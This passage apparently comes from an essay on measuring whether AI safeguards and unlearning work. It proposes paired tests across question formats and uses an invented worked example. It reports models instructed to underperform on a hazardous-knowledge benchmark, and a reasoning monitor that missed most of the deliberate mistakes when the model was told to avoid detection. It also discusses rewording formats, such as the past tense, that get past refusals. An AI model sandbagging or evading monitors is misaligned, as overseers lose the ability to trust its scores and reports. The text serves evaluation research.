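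None of these practices compares the same items across formats. Gringras notes that neither the European Union's AI Act nor NIST AI 800-2, a United States guidance document on testing, requires such a comparison.

### Refusals and deliberate mistakes

Testers also have to decide how to count refusals when they measure a model's knowledge. On 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct. These scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 mistakes. SecureBio leaves refused questions out when it scores its own tests, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%.

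The lowest of the three scores is what a user would get, the highest is an upper limit on what the model knows, and the middle one estimates what it knows, assuming it knows as much about the refused questions as about the others. The result also shows that a current model can refuse many multiple-choice questions, whereas the small Llama model almost never did. A low multiple-choice score is therefore no longer good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, unless the tester also counts how many questions the model refused.

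Wrong answers can also be misleading. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP on purpose, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. By the usual retained share, the models would appear to have lost 27% of their knowledge, although they had lost none. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. These results show that a low score alone can't prove that unlearning worked. They aren't evidence that the models underperform by choice, since the models were following instructions.

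### A minimal paired test

A better test can keep the direct requests and add comparisons around them:

1. Put every item to the model in each format, and check that each version makes sense by itself and has the same answer.
2. Give the same versions to an untreated model, which shows how well the format works when nothing is suppressing the answer.
3. Give them to a model that never learned the facts, which shows how much the wording gives away.
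4. Match every item with a harmless one in the same format, to measure over-refusal.
5. Record separately whether the model tries to answer (willingness), whether the answer is right (knowledge), and whether someone could act on it (usefulness).

For a refusal-trained model, the untreated version can be a helpful-only one, although outside researchers rarely have access to it. Its score is also an imperfect upper limit. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35, below the ordinary version's 0.40. Different training runs can produce different abilities, so a tester shouldn't conclude much from small gaps.

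A model that never learned the facts is harder to find, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are small and were filtered only for hazardous biology. A partial substitute is to ask the tested model similar questions about facts that became public after its training ended. If it does nearly as well on those, much of its score on the original questions comes from their wording or its general reasoning.

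Suppose 200 invented people, including Oostkamp, each have a secret picnic spot. A model learns all 200 spots, and its developer then trains it not to reveal them. The harmless items ask about 200 spots that other people have made public. In the invented results below, "usable" means a reader could find the spot from the reply alone.

| Format | Tries to answer | Correct | Correct, never learned | Correct, untreated | Usable | Harmless items refused |
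| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 4% | 3% | 2% | 82% | 2% | 3% |
| Four options | 96% | 58% | 31% | 91% | 0% | 1% |
| Past tense | 60% | 34% | 2% | 80% | 22% | 4% |
| Italian | 8% | 5% | 2% | 72% | 3% | 15% |

The first row is almost no evidence of what the model knows, because the model tried to answer only 4% of the direct questions. If every refusal concealed a correct answer, the model would know 99% of the answers. Yet an ordinary test would end with this row, which looks like a success.

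The second row shows that much of the knowledge remains. The retained share is (58 − 31)/(91 − 31), or 45%. The baseline is 31%, the score of the model that never learned the spots, instead of 25%, to allow for hints in the options. None of the replies is usable, because each is only a letter.

The past-tense row is the most serious because a user could act on more than a fifth of the replies. The model tried to answer 120 of the 200 questions, got 68 right and gave usable directions in 44. The retained share is 41%, slightly lower than with four options.

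In Italian the model reveals very little, with a retained share of 4%, but it also refuses 15% of the harmless questions, five times as many as in English. The developer may have made the model more likely to refuse Italian questions about picnic spots in general. A score that counted only leaks would have rated the Italian result nearly as good as the result for direct questions.

Such a test is feasible. With 20 tries per question, the secret items need 48,000 replies (200 items, four formats and three models), and the harmless items need another 16,000 from the safeguarded model. The total of 64,000 is close to the number Gringras scored. Checking usefulness takes more work because someone with the right expertise has to read the answers, but they could read a random sample.

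### Direct requests and the limits of any list

Every test should still include direct requests. They are easy to run and don't need rewording that might change their meaning. A fixed set also lets developers compare models and notice when a new version gets worse. Many people who want harmful help probably just ask for it, so direct requests cover much of ordinary misuse. A model that fails on them has a serious problem, even if it does well in other formats.

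The main weakness of direct-request tests as a measure of progress is that models come to score nearly perfectly on them. OpenAI introduced its harder conversations because models were already scoring near the top on its earlier standard tests. When several models refuse more than 99% of direct requests, the remaining differences between them are more likely to appear in other formats.

Testers who add formats still need an assumption, because users can always invent a format that is not on the list. Publishing the list also encourages developers to train on it, and scores can then rise without much change on other formats, as the coverage view would predict. Testers can hold back some formats, as OpenAI held back an attacker model, and replace them once developers have seen them.

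Resisting held-back formats supports only a modest conclusion. If a model resists ten formats drawn at random from everything users might try, up to 26% of all formats could still work, since a model with that weakness would resist all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10). Users' attempts are also not random, because people repeat and share whatever works. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and runs new automated attacks, so its list can grow. To keep a safety claim current, testers have to keep adding formats after release, including the ones that users discover.
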